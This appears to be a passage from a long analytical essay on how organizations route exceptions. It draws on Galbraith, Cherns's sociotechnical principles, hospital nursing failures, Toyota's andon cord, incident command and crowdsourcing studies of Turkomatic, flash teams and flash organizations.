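Daft and Lengel cite a study of 25 organizational decisions in which managers often had to define the problem themselves, with few clear options or facts to start from. Suppose a factory has to decide whether to delay an order. If the managers agree to ship it as soon as a missing part arrives, they only need to know when the part will arrive. But if the sales manager wants to keep the customer and the production manager wants to avoid overtime, they first have to decide which matters more in this case, and the arrival date won't settle that.

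They argue that people need "rich" communication to do this, meaning communication that can quickly change someone's understanding. Conversation in person ranks highest because people can correct a misunderstanding at once and notice each other's tone and expression. Telephone calls come next, followed by personal letters and memos, then impersonal documents, and finally tables of numbers. A table is still better for sending a hundred stock levels, because people don't need to discuss what the numbers mean.

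So Galbraith's remedies are not always interchangeable. A vertical information system can give a manager more facts, but it can't make two departments agree about what the facts mean. Group meetings and other lateral relations are better for that. Daft and Lengel ranked seven ways of coordinating, from meetings, best for resolving ambiguity, to rules, best for familiar problems. They called the ranking tentative because nobody had tested it as a whole.

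Galbraith had already allowed for part of this objection by suggesting that decisions move down the hierarchy when the facts are ambiguous. Daft and Lengel's argument is therefore stronger against his definition of uncertainty than against his advice.

Later research gives that advice some support. In their review of the field, Joseph and Sengul (2025) report that senior managers may pay less attention to ambiguous signals than junior managers do, because local conditions are harder to interpret from higher up. For example, a foreman may recognize a problem from an odd machine noise that would mean nothing to a senior manager reading about it in a report.

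Moving the decision down works less well when the ambiguity comes from a conflict between departments. If the sales and production managers each decide whether to delay the order, they may reach opposite answers. They have to agree, or somebody with authority over both has to choose. The best direction to send an exception (up, down or sideways) therefore depends both on how ambiguous it is and on whether the people closest to it can settle among themselves what it means.

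*Coordination in Fast-Response Organizations* (2006) studies a medical trauma centre, where some exceptions leave no time for a meeting and mistakes can be catastrophic. It argues that a theory of rules and structures doesn't fully explain how such teams coordinate, and emphasizes how staff combine their expertise and respond to one another during treatment. They may challenge a colleague's judgement or depart from a protocol when it no longer suits the patient. This can be classed as direct contact in Galbraith's terms, but that explains little about how a team does it well under pressure.

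### Research since 2000

Joseph and Sengul's review covers 350 articles from leading management journals between 2000 and 2023. Contingency theory, the broader view that the best structure depends on circumstances, had become less popular by then, but studies in a variety of settings continued to support it. Researchers also paid more attention to how the fit between structure and circumstances changes over time. A company may need one structure while inventing a product and another while producing it in quantity. In some models, companies do best by letting units search for new ideas separately for a while and then centralizing decisions to combine the results.

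Several findings count against a simple rule that uncertain work needs less formal structure. Joseph and Sengul describe a 2006 study which found that, among new ventures in turbulent, emerging industries, those with more formal rules and specialized roles performed better. A new company may have so little structure that its staff waste time deciding who should do what. Other researchers used computer models to show that hierarchy becomes useful when many choices depend on one another, as one would expect from Galbraith's account of the common superior.

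Joseph and Sengul also found the field fragmented, with different definitions of organizations, design choices and human behaviour. A separate 2020 review by Joseph and Vibha Gaba covered the information-processing research. Much of the newer work concerns what managers notice as well as how much information they can process. Corporate managers tend to focus on strategy for the whole firm, while divisional managers focus on operations. An operational exception sent to head office may therefore receive little attention even when the person who gets it has time.

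## Is it better to settle exceptions where they arise?

If senior managers pay little attention to operational exceptions, it may be better not to send them up. This was roughly the view of the sociotechnical school, a movement of researchers and consultants that began at the Tavistock Institute in London in the 1940s and tried to design the technology and the social side of work together. In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the institute, condensed the school's advice into nine principles. One of them, as Mumford restates it in *Socio-Technical Design*, is that an organization that can't eliminate a variance (a deviation from expected standards) should control it as close as possible to where it originates. The group that experiences the problem should solve it, not a supervisor.

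### Why the person on the spot might decide best

According to Psych Safety's *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, Cherns defended this rule on grounds of efficiency and reliability, not morality. The person closest to an exception usually has the most current information. A press operator who sees metal feeding in at an angle can straighten it immediately, while a manager upstairs would need her to describe the problem and might ask about details she hadn't thought to mention. Cherns also held that information should go first to where people need it to act. Mumford notes that bureaucratic companies instead collect figures on a group's efficiency and give them to management.

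Delay can also make the damage worse. If the press makes one part a minute and the operator needs five minutes to straighten the metal, the plant loses five parts. In the earlier overload example, a manager who was busy 75% of the time took two hours on average to decide an exception. In that time the operator would have made 120 crooked parts or, if she had stopped the press, lost 120 good ones.

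People who fix their own work can also learn from it. Spear and Bowen (1999), in *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System*, describe a team of mattress makers at Aisin Seiki, a Toyota group company, who had previously done only their own standard tasks. After they began solving problems, they redesigned the way they attached edging tape and cut the defect rate by 90%. A leader taught them to form and test hypotheses, so the case is stronger evidence for local problem solving with a teacher nearby than for leaving people to solve problems alone.

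Local control requires skills that people seldom use, and Cherns recommended that groups have more skills than their daily work needs. This looks wasteful in Garicano's model. In the repair-shop example, a worker who learned all ten faults would keep only 30% of a full day's output, compared with about 70% each in a team with an expert manager. But a group can divide the rare skills among its members. If eight workers all learn the two most common faults, and each learns a different one of the other eight, they can fix everything between them. After learning three faults each and spending about a tenth of their time answering one another's questions, they would each keep about 69% of a full day's output, almost as much as with a manager. This works only if they know whom to ask. Garicano assumed that people don't know this, but members of a small group that has worked together for years probably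 do.

Galbraith would not have objected to the press operator's repair, since the crooked metal affected only her machine. He and Cherns differ more over exceptions that cross departments. Galbraith would look for a common superior or a lateral relation to handle them, while Cherns's principles favour redrawing the groups so that one group can deal with the whole problem.

Many economists similarly recommend giving decisions to whoever has the relevant knowledge. Dosi, Marengo and Virgillito (2021) argue in *Hierarchies, Knowledge, and Power Inside Organizations* that firms usually depart from this advice because the people at the top divide up decisions more finely than the work requires, to keep control. If they are right, a firm's decision to send an exception to a manager is only weak evidence that the manager is the best person to decide it.

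The history of sociotechnical design gives this argument some support. By 1973, Swedish industry had between 500 and 1,000 projects to improve work, and at Volvo's Kalmar plant a single group assembled an entire car. But Mumford reports that few such efforts of the 1970s had long-term success, partly because companies thought bureaucracy was safer. Engineers feared for their status, and Italian managers went back to the old methods after an economic crisis in 1974. None of this shows that local groups made worse decisions. In the Swedish projects, however, self-managing groups separated by space and time found it harder to coordinate than groups organized bureaucratically, and they needed excellent information systems.

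### Repairs that hide the cause

Fixing a problem where it arises can work and still keep the organization from learning about it. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures*, watched 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medicine. The other 166 were problems, meaning that something a nurse needed was missing or something got in the way of a task. A problem came up about once every hour and a half.

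For 93% of the problems, the nurse did just enough to continue caring for the patient. Only 7% of responses drew attention to the problem in a way that might have led someone to remove its cause. One night-shift nurse ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit's stock. Her patients had clean beds within minutes, but the people who supplied the linen had no way of knowing that her ward had run short, and the other unit now had less.

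Coping with such failures took an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift. Putting up with them can be rational for each nurse even when it wastes the hospital's time. Suppose a ward runs out of linen three times a week and each shortage takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, for a total of 26 hours a year. If five hours of calls and meetings would fix the supply for good, the hospital would recover that time in ten weeks. But if ten nurses share the shifts equally, each loses only 2.6 hours a year, so none of them would save time within the year by spending five hours on the cause. A nurse who did so would also have to take those hours from her patients.

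Tucker and Edmondson found the nurses dedicated and capable. Nine of the ten they watched for a whole shift stayed late without pay, for an average of 45 minutes. The researchers blamed three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths: nurses took personal responsibility for solving problems, units ran efficiently with no spare staff time, and empowerment left nurses to manage without a supervisor at hand. Seventy per cent of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to work through daily disruptions alone. Nurses who needed help often went to people they were close to, who were not necessarily those best able to correct the problem.

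This evidence damages Cherns's rule less than it first appears to. In 91% of the problems, information or materials had failed to reach the nurse properly, so the cause often lay in another department. The linen shortage appeared on the ward but began with the supplier. On a strict reading of the rule, the supplier should control the problem, but can do so only if somebody reports it to them. The study is therefore mainly evidence against letting whoever meets a problem patch it and move on. It also can't show how much better the hospitals would have done with more reporting, because it didn't compare them with hospitals where nurses reported most problems.

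Spear and Bowen found that many managers outside Toyota encourage workers to try to solve a problem before asking for help. They thought this was a mistake because each worker then has to judge when a problem is big enough to mention, and by that time evidence about its cause may have disappeared.

### Toyota's cord

Workers on a Toyota assembly line can call for help by pulling an overhead cord or pressing a button. A popular version of the story says that any worker can stop the whole factory. Even Toyota UK's *Andon* describes the alert as halting production automatically, and explains only in reply to a reader's question that there is first some time to fix the problem. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's own description, and other accounts fill in the details:

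1. **The worker notices that something is wrong.** At Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, fitting the right front seat of a Camry takes seven tasks and 55 seconds. Marks on the floor divide the work area into tenths. A worker who is still on the fourth task at the sixth mark, 33 seconds in, knows he is behind.
2. **He pulls the cord.** A numbered lamp shows which station needs help. The line keeps moving.
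3. **A team leader comes to help.** Each worker has a designated helper, so nobody has to work out whose job it is to respond.
4. **They fix the problem or the line stops.** If they fix it in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line carries on. Otherwise it stops at the end of the work cycle, when workers have finished a complete job.
5. **People look for the cause later.** If the same problem keeps coming back, the team studies it away from the line.

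Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) puts the time between the call and the stop at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. A stop affects one segment of the line, and small stocks of cars between segments keep the others going for up to about ten minutes. If the team leader can't solve the problem, she turns to her own designated helper. Spear and Bowen found that in some plants this chain of helpers had three to five links and ended with the plant manager.

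Toyota's cord combines local repair with upward referral. The people who fix the seat can see it in front of them, and the decision usually goes up only one level. The worker also reports the problem before anyone knows whether it matters. If no help comes, for instance because the helper is overloaded, the line stops and everyone can see it. In the Virtual Design Team simulation, an overloaded manager instead leaves faults in the design.

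The arrangement depends on helpers who are free most of the time. In *Understanding the 4S Help Chain, Part 1* (Lean Enterprise Institute), Matt Zayko describes working on the line at NUMMI, a California plant that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors. His team leader covered five stations, and although workers across the plant called for help thousands of times a day, the line rarely stopped.

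Suppose each of the five workers calls once an hour and each call takes 30 seconds. The leader is busy for only two and a half minutes an hour and can nearly always come at once. If the process is so unstable that each worker calls 20 times an hour, she is busy for 50 minutes. The queueing formula then gives an average of three minutes from call to repair, which is more than three job cycles. This is somewhat too high, because at most five workers can be waiting for her, but she would still often miss the deadline. According to Lean Blog's summary of their handbook on Toyota's methods, Jeffrey Liker and David Meier therefore advise companies not to introduce the cord until they have a stable process and enough people to respond.

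Workers also have to be willing to pull the cord. In 2007 Schifferes reported in the BBC article *The triumph of lean production* that workers at Georgetown pulled it 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice. He attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Liker later told Mark Graban of Lean Blog that Ford had made a serious attempt. It had worked with former Toyota people and appointed team leaders to answer calls, but its finance department said it might abolish those posts unless they proved their value. The plants differed in other ways, so the figures can't show how much of the gap came from mistrust. Still, a thousandfold difference is very hard to explain by fewer problems at Ford.

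### Incident command

During a fire, there is little time for several levels of approval, but crews that each act on their own judgment can endanger one another. California firefighters developed the incident command system in the 1970s to organize emergency work quickly. Moynihan, in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, a report for the IBM Center for the Business of Government, describes the system as a blend of hierarchy and network.

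Typically, the first officer to arrive takes command and assesses the scene. As more crews come, the commander divides the work among them and puts someone in charge of each part. Particular decisions can then move to whoever knows most about them. Suppose a crew in a burning warehouse finds leaking chemicals, and the only person there who understands them is a firefighter two ranks below the commander. The firefighter can decide how close the crews may go and what they should spray. The commander stays in command, hears what the firefighter has decided and can still order everyone out if the roof weakens. Once the leak is sealed, the firefighter returns to their ordinary role.

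Here the firefighter knows more, while the commander has the wider view and the final authority. An exception that requires the firefighter's knowledge can therefore go down the hierarchy without anyone changing rank.

Researchers disagree about how much central command a large emergency needs. Groenendaal and colleagues contrast a hierarchical chain of command with a model that leaves more decisions to the separate organizations. They place Bigley and Roberts's 2001 study of a fire department on the side of hierarchy. But Bigley and Roberts also describe the department's command system as remarkably flexible, so their study gives little support to a hierarchy in which every decision must come from the top. *Situational incident command in the fire service*, published by NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety, includes a favourable comment on the fire service's first steps away from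 strict hierarchy. It cites a form of command in which leaders say exactly what subordinates must accomplish but not necessarily how. Cherns likewise wanted designers to specify no more than was essential.

The system succeeded against forest fires, and in 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security asked emergency responders at all levels of government to use it. But it seemed to fail in the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Moynihan reports that none of the official reviews afterwards questioned the basic approach, but that doesn't show it would have worked if people had applied it better. People can let an expert decide only if they know who the expert is and trust that person. Crews that train together can establish this in advance, but agencies that first meet in a disaster may have to do so during the response.

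### Triggers set in advance

With Toyota's time limit, workers don't have to judge whether a problem is important enough to mention. Nelson Repenning and Don Kieffer of the MIT Sloan School of Management recommend similar devices for other kinds of work. MIT Sloan describes their approach, dynamic work design, as a way to get problems to the people best placed to solve them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Approach to Designing Work* distinguishes a trigger, a test that moves work from individuals to a group when something goes wrong, from a check, a scheduled meeting that takes place whether or not anything has gone wrong.

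A trigger is easier to write than a rule, because it only has to detect that something is wrong. A 55-second limit catches anything that makes a worker late, even if nobody foresaw it, but it misses problems that cause no delay. Galbraith's dispatcher would not have set it off, since his long job was running on time when the rush order arrived. A tighter limit catches more problems but produces more false alarms, and each takes up a helper's time.

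The article's main example is the purchasing office of an oil company it calls RefineCo. Staff could turn a complete request into an order in five to ten minutes, but a difficult one took one to two hours of emails. When they couldn't get the facts, they often guessed. The mistakes were discovered later, when the order, delivery record and invoice didn't match and the computer system blocked payment to the supplier. By then the office had a backlog, and suppliers were refusing to deliver until the company paid its bills. Like the nurses' repairs, the guesses kept work moving at first but caused problems elsewhere.

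The office introduced two triggers. If a request lacked anything on a standard checklist, staff returned it immediately. If it was for something unusual, they put it in a separate pile, which the whole team worked through together at 2 p.m. each day. Departments that sent a complete request by 7 a.m. got their order by 2 p.m. the same day. The office eventually needed the equivalent of two fewer full-time staff, and after the company applied the lessons at its other US sites, it paid more than 90% of its invoices on time.

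The consultants who helped design the changes also reported the results and gave no comparison with an unchanged office, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. The case does show that a call for help need not go to a superior. Most of the difficult requests needed a short telephone call or help from a colleague who had seen something similar, and the daily meeting gave staff time for both.

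### Deciding an exception and reporting it

Settling an exception where it arises works best when the exception affects only the people handling it and they have the facts, skill and permission to settle it. It is also attractive when delay would do more harm than a slightly worse decision, or when a mistake is easy to reverse. The press operator meets all of these conditions, but the dispatcher doesn't because his choice affects another department.

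Who should settle an exception and who should hear about it are separate questions. Work usually can't continue until someone makes a decision, but a report can often wait until the end of the day. Suppose the workers in the overload example settle 16 of each day's 20 exceptions and write a one-line note about each. The manager spends two hours on the other four and 16 minutes reading the notes, at a minute each. If six of the notes mention the same late delivery, she can call the supplier, even though none of the six workers needed her help that day.

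A worker can report a problem to a manager in another department. Tucker and Edmondson describe an oncology nurse who received a child from intensive care in a specialized bed that should have stayed there. Returning the bed would have solved the immediate problem, but she also called the nurse manager in intensive care so that the manager could explain the mistake to the inexperienced nurse who had sent it. She began the call by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

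Reporting after the event is too late when a mistake could be serious and permanent. A clinic can let its receptionist waive small fees and list them for a manager to read on Friday, but it shouldn't let her change a patient's dose and report it later. Reports also stop coming if nobody acts on them. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that her colleagues used to suggest changes, but no one seemed to listen and "now no one bothers trying".

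## Do crowd workers need a manager when the workflow fails?

The nurse whose colleagues had stopped suggesting changes still had a manager to talk to, but someone doing small paid tasks on a crowd platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk often has nobody. If a step in the workflow makes no sense to her, she can guess what the requester wanted or leave the task for someone else. The requester may learn of the problem only from a strange answer, or may not learn of it at all.

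This does little harm when a job is simple enough to plan completely, such as labelling photographs. From 2011, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford built systems for harder jobs, where someone had to be able to change the plan along the way. They tried giving that power to the workers, to the requester and to a hierarchy of team leaders.

### Workers who split their own tasks

Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann developed Turkomatic at Berkeley in 2011 and 2012. It let crowd workers write the workflow themselves. A requester typed in a job in plain language, such as planning a trip, and the program applied a procedure called price-divide-solve:

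1. A worker sees a task and the payment for it, and judges whether the task is small enough to do for that price.
2. If it is, the worker does it.
3. If it is too big, the worker splits it into smaller tasks. The program posts each of these, and the procedure starts again for each one.
4. Other workers check the results and combine the pieces into an answer to the larger task.

This is recursive delegation carried out by people, without a manager at any level of the tree.

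Most unsupervised crowd runs produced an unsuitable workflow or an unsuccessful result, according to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of research summaries. The most common failure was derailment, in which the procedure kept producing new steps and never finished. Some workers were unsure how small a task should be. Others wrote subtasks that one person could do but separate people could not, much as two strangers would struggle to write alternate paragraphs of a story. Workers who had lost sight of the whole job sometimes restated an earlier task as a subtask. For instance, someone who sees only "decide what the group will do each day" might create the subtask "plan the trip", and the crowd would start the whole job over.

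Even a little of this can keep a job from finishing. Suppose workers split a share *p* of all tasks into *k* subtasks each and complete the rest. Each task then leads to an average of *p* × *k* new ones. If they split 30% of tasks into three, that average is 0.9, and a job takes 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 tasks on average. If they split 40%, the average is 1.2, and there is about an 18% chance that the job never ends. In a well-run job, workers split fewer tasks as the tasks get smaller. A restated task is as big as the original, so workers are no less likely to split it.

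Two changes kept workflows from derailing. In one, expert workers split and solved the tasks, and they reached solutions quickly. In the other, requesters watched the workflow grow in an editor and changed it when it went wrong. 1Cademy reports that every workflow in which requesters intervened led to a correct solution.

The requesters could give feedback and have unsuccessful tasks redone, and they knew what the job was for. 1Cademy explains that workers without a requester's input have to plan with only a limited understanding of what the requester wants, whereas a designer and a client usually work towards a solution together. Promoting a crowd worker to manager would not have supplied that understanding unless the requester had briefed the worker first.

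Because the experts succeeded, it is hard to conclude that the workers needed a manager. Ordinary workers who saw only fragments of a job planned it badly, but both greater skill and intervention from the requester helped. Intervention also takes the requester's time. A requester can easily look over ten tasks, but one who has to inspect a thousand is like Galbraith's overloaded manager.

### Experts with a fixed workflow

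In 2014, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues at Stanford took the planning away from the workers and hired experts to do the work. For *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, they recruited freelancers from oDesk (now Upwork) and linked their tasks in a fixed workflow. One workflow turned a rough sketch of an app into a working prototype. A designer drew a mock-up, a researcher listed its usability faults, and the designer revised it. A developer then built a prototype, the researcher tested it with at least three users, and the developer fixed the problems they found.

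The group's software, Foundry, notified workers when their next task was ready. It also handled one kind of exception, late tasks, automatically. It requested a new estimate from the person responsible, recalculated the start times of all later tasks and emailed everyone affected. If a task needed more people, the person responsible could ask the requester to approve a new hire. One team brought in a developer who knew how to connect an app to Facebook.

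Foundry helped less when the plan itself was wrong. The requester could pause the work and edit the workflow, but teams tended to solve problems within the existing steps. Some problems had nothing to do with the steps. In a team making an animated film, the director and the illustrator had a heated argument over artistic direction, and the director fired and replaced the illustrator.

Retelny and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They randomly divided 22 experts into six teams and asked each team to build a simple party-planning app. Three teams received the workflow, while the other three could use the same chat and shared folder but had to make their own plan.

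| Team | Paid work time | Time by the clock | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workflow 1** | 11 h 02 min | 17 h 16 min | $212 |
| **Workflow 2** | 13 h 52 min | 24 h 10 min | $365 |
| **Workflow 3** | 14 h 13 min | 23 h 51 min | $216 |
| **Self-managed 1** | 14 h 30 min | 37 h 03 min | $322 |
| **Self-managed 2** | 29 h 20 min | 12 h 24 min | $613 |
| **Self-managed 3** | 27 h 30 min | 37 h 01 min | $431 |

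The workflow teams needed an average of 13 hours of paid work and the self-managed teams almost 24. The *p*-value was 0.05, the lowest possible in a one-sided test of this kind with six teams, because only one of the 20 ways to pick three teams out of six picks the three fastest. But the slowest workflow team beat the fastest self-managed team by only 17 minutes. If those two had finished in the opposite order, the *p*-value would have been 0.10.

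The self-managed teams sometimes did steps out of order or skipped them. For example, they tested a rough mock-up with users but never evaluated the software. Members also invented work for themselves while waiting for a colleague. A team's success depended largely on whether its members happened to be good at managing a project. The team with the most paid hours still finished in the least elapsed time, so the workflow's clearest advantage was in paid hours.

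The experiment compared having a plan with having none, so it provides little evidence about managers. The researchers watched the chat in all six teams, answered questions and replaced anyone who left, so both groups had the same people to turn to. The app was also simple enough to plan in advance, and Galbraith would expect a plan to work well for such a task. Retelny and colleagues wrote that later studies should compare flash teams with the same teams under project managers.

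### When the workflow gets in the way

The next study from Stanford looked at what workflows prevent people from doing. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, followed 22 workers in six teams that used workflows to build websites. (The 2014 experiment also had 22 workers in six teams, but only three of those teams had a workflow.)

The steps depended on each other, so one problem could stop a whole project. 1Cademy's *Workflows Make it Difficult to Respond to Contingencies* (2021) gives the example of a worker who drops out, leaving every later step waiting for a replacement. People working on different steps also had little contact with each other, so an early decision was more likely to cause trouble later. For example, a designer might draw a page around a live map, and the developer who starts two days later might not know how to build one. By then,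 the designer may have been paid and left.

Workers sometimes saw a better way to proceed but could not take it, which 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021) attributes to the workflow's strict limits. Since each person could finish a step alone, the workflow also encouraged people to think about their own step more than about the finished website. These workers lacked permission to change the plan. A manager could have given it case by case, but a requester could also have given it to everyone at the start.

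Whether that freedom would have been enough depends on how workers use it. 1Cademy's summaries contrast the workflow teams with role-based teams, whose members have roles such as designer or developer but no fixed sequence of steps. These members talked as they worked and could respond to mistakes and carry out better ideas together. But according to 1Cademy's *Workflows Encode the Best Practices* (2021), they also made inconsistent plans, did things in a poor order and missed essential steps, much like the self-managed teams of 2014.

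This contrast suggests that workers can adapt without a superior, though with some loss of discipline, but the evidence is weak. The study's own sample was six workflow teams, so it is unclear how closely the role-based teams matched them. The contrast also covers how people behaved, not how good their websites were. Some role-based teams might have had a leader too, since "leader" is a role.

Retelny and colleagues made some recommendations that need a manager and some that don't. 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists a "panic button" that workers could press when they think a task needs redesigning, and project managers who would respond. Like Toyota's cord, the button would let a worker report a problem without having to solve it, but only if someone responded. Another suggestion was to let workers return a faulty piece to an earlier step. The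 problem would then go to the person who caused it rather than to a manager, provided that person was still on the job.

1Cademy's *Supporting Open-Ended Adaptation in Future Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) describes a proposal to let workers on future platforms design their own workflows and keep editing them as they work. Turkomatic had already shown how badly this could go when workers knew little about the job, so the proposal also called for workers to be able to communicate and adapt as a group.

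### Changes reviewed one level up

Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, in *Flash Organizations* (2017), combined that freedom with a hierarchy. Their earlier pilots of flash teams on open-ended projects kept failing because nobody could break the goals down completely beforehand. A flash organization therefore has roles instead of a fixed workflow, with a leader at the top, then team leads, and most other workers below them.

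Anyone in the organization can propose a change to the plan. The method comes from version control, the software that lets many programmers edit the same code:

1. A worker makes a copy of the current plan and edits it. The edit can add a task, extend a deadline, create a role or even rearrange the hierarchy.
2. Foundry marks the differences and sends the proposal to the person one level up.
3. An alert appears in a chat channel that the whole organization can read, and anyone can comment.
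4. The reviewer accepts or rejects the proposal.
5. If the reviewer accepts it, Foundry updates the plan, tells the people affected and hires anyone new the plan requires. If the change conflicts with someone else's, the reviewer sorts it out.

Valentine and colleagues didn't want only the leader to be able to edit the plan, because it would lose good ideas from below, but they also saw that letting everyone edit it freely might lead to chaos when people disagreed.

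Galbraith would probably have asked whether sending exceptions up one level was enough. If a designer proposes a feature that creates a week of work for the database team, the proposal goes to the design lead, who is not responsible for databases. The database team's lead can object only if he notices the alert in the shared channel. The system therefore relied on a lateral relation between team leads to catch problems the hierarchy might miss.

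The researchers tested the system on three projects. A medical student wanted an app that would let ambulance crews report injuries to the hospital from the road. A group of game makers wanted a storytelling card game with a companion app, and someone at the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning client workshops. None of the project leaders was an expert in crowd work. Together, the projects had 93 workers, including 22 team leads, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours at a cost of about $89,000. All three projects finished within the allotted six weeks, and three outside experts judged the quality of each acceptable.

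Foundry recorded 566 changes to the plans, almost nine for every ten tasks. Many were additions to an unfinished plan, so not all were exceptions, but some were responses to events nobody had planned for. For example, user tests of the ambulance app showed that it did not suit severe injuries. The leader sketched a new design, and his team leads proposed 15 more tasks to build it. He also needed someone who understood American medical privacy law. Nobody on Upwork had that expertise, so he hired a web security engineer in Egypt to learn it and put the engineer in touch with a university compliance officer.

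Most changes came from team leads. The paper's text credits them with 68.2%, project leaders with 9.4% and other team members with 22.4%. But the paper's own figures for each project imply that the last two percentages are the wrong way round. Converting those figures into numbers of changes gives this:

| Project | Leaders | Team leads | Members | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambulance app** | 24 | 311 | 0 | 335 |
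| **Card game** | 24 | 54 | 35 | 113 |
| **Workshop website** | 79 | 21 | 18 | 118 |
| **Total** | 127 (22.4%) | 386 (68.2%) | 53 (9.4%) | 566 |

The mistake in the text makes ordinary members look more than twice as active in changing the plan as they were. Even the corrected figures may be inexact. They show no changes by members of the ambulance project, yet Valentine and colleagues describe a marketer on that project who proposed four changes to its website. Perhaps they counted him as a team lead.

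Valentine and colleagues do not report how many proposals the reviewers turned down or how long people waited for an answer. A team lead who approved everything without reading it would have produced the same totals. No one ranked above the project leaders to review the 127 changes they made. So the figures show that people used the system to change their plans, but not whether the reviews prevented mistakes.

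The reviewers were probably not overloaded. The median was four changes a day in each organization, and there was one team lead for about every three other workers, compared with one manager for 40 workers in the earlier overload example. Flash organizations therefore had plenty of spare managerial time, and a project with fewer leads might have moved more slowly.

Workers handled some problems themselves instead of sending them up for review. When only small bugs were left to fix, they saw little point in updating the task list, so they found, claimed and fixed the bugs as they talked. This was much like the control at the source that Cherns recommended. Some workers thought the plan had become too easy to change and wished the leaders had planned more carefully at the start.

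### Repairs nobody announced

Another paper, *Backstage Repair Work as an Occasion for Producing Authority*, shows how people in flash organizations went outside the official system to deal with problems. It analyses messages from three of these organizations, including private messages that the workers agreed to share after the projects ended. The projects have different names in this paper, but they produced a storytelling card game, an ambulance app and a workshop website for a consulting firm. They are almost certainly the same three as in the other paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

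When a tool, a process or a person fell short, people usually switched from a public channel to a private one to fix the problem. Managers took part in these private conversations much more often than other workers. On the card game project, a programmer had trouble uploading a file to the platform the clients used to run the project. His manager told him to share a link instead and not to worry about the platform. The clients valued the platform for its record of the project, but they found out only at the end that neither the programmer nor his manager had documented any work there since.

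Managers on the other two projects quietly stopped using the platform too. Workers also used it to propose changes for review, so the count of 566 changes must leave out decisions people made elsewhere.

Workers sometimes kept quiet about requests as well as tools. On the ambulance project, a manager and a programmer privately agreed that one of the client's suggestions was unreasonable at that stage, and ignored it. They did the same with other suggestions. They may have been right about the technical difficulty, but only the client could say whether a feature was worth the trouble, and they never referred these exceptions to the client.

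The same privacy could hide problems from people lower in the hierarchy. The card game's clients were unhappy with the poems a team of writers had produced, and told one of the writers. She offered to combine the others' work into new poems, and the clients accepted. She then split the remaining work between herself and a few writers whose style the clients liked. The other writers never heard what was wrong, so they had little chance to improve.

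The researchers list 23 one-off decisions that changed a project's tools, methods or staff, and record how the rest of the organization heard about each one.

| How others learned of the decision | Card game | Ambulance app | Workshop website | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody announced it** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| **People acted on it without mentioning a change** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| **Someone announced it and nobody objected** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
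| **Someone questioned it, but it went ahead** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Only five of the 23 decisions led to an open announcement or discussion. One was a vote on whether to switch the workshop website to different programming software. The two managers who organized the vote had already discussed the switch with the client, but did not mention this. Their side won, and several people who had spent weeks on the old software then struggled to contribute.

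These private repairs also had advantages. People could admit a mistake without embarrassment, and the manager on the card game project used private messages to coach a less experienced programmer. But a problem could take a long time to reach the right person. The ambulance client spent about nine days asking one manager after another whether the hospital could see an ambulance's location. Some thought the feature was finished, and others sent him to a colleague. Eventually they pointed him to a programmer who was not a manager but had worked on both the screens and the database behind them. That programmer tested the feature, fixed another fault and began directing the remaining work on it.

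The client had the most authority on the project, so he had nobody above him to ask. He needed someone lower down who could see both halves of the system. The programmer had no formal rank but had the wide view that Galbraith expected of a common superior.

Referring an exception to the manager works poorly when it concerns the manager's own instructions. A designer who joined the ambulance project halfway through pointed out publicly that his manager's instructions contradicted the platform's. He also suggested better ways to organize the team's files, and she asked him to concentrate on his tasks. He later downloaded the team's designs to a personal folder, and the researchers could not tell whether he meant to organize or steal them. The manager reported him to another manager and to the client, and he was dismissed from the project. The designer had written to the client himself, but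 the client asked a manager he already knew for advice on the messages and never replied.

Being a manager did not guarantee influence either. On the workshop project, a manager who ignored private messages lost his position, and a team member in constant contact with the client became the most powerful person on the project. The researchers suggest that official positions might matter more in organizations of crowd workers, because everyone starts as a stranger. In an established company, a worker with a problem might call a friend in another department instead.

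### Was it the manager or the freedom?

These studies don't show whether a crowd needs a manager, because every flash organization included review from above. Valentine and colleagues claimed only that such organizations can complete complex, open-ended work. They chose a field study because they were not trying to show that one arrangement was better than another.

The failed pilots with flash teams come closest to a comparison, but too much changed between the pilots and the flash organizations to show which change mattered. In the flash organizations, people could edit the plan, a hierarchy reviewed their edits, and new workers could be hired throughout the project. The freedom to edit the plan may explain the success, in which case reviewers may have added little beyond delay. But the reviewers may also have kept the edits consistent, and without them the same freedom might have ended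 like an unsupervised run of Turkomatic.

Researchers could test this directly by giving several teams the same open-ended project and letting all of them edit the plan. In half of the teams, a lead would have to approve each change. In the others, a change would take effect unless a colleague objected within an hour. Researchers could then compare the finished products, the time people spent waiting and the number of changes later reversed. To find out why a lead helped, they could also give some leads extra information but no power to approve changes, and others that power but no extra information.

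Cost may be one reason why nobody ran such a test. The cheapest flash organization cost $6,650, so 40 like it would cost $266,000. The teams in the 2014 experiment cost an average of $360 each, so 40 of those would cost about $14,400. But their app was simple, so they had little reason to change the plan.

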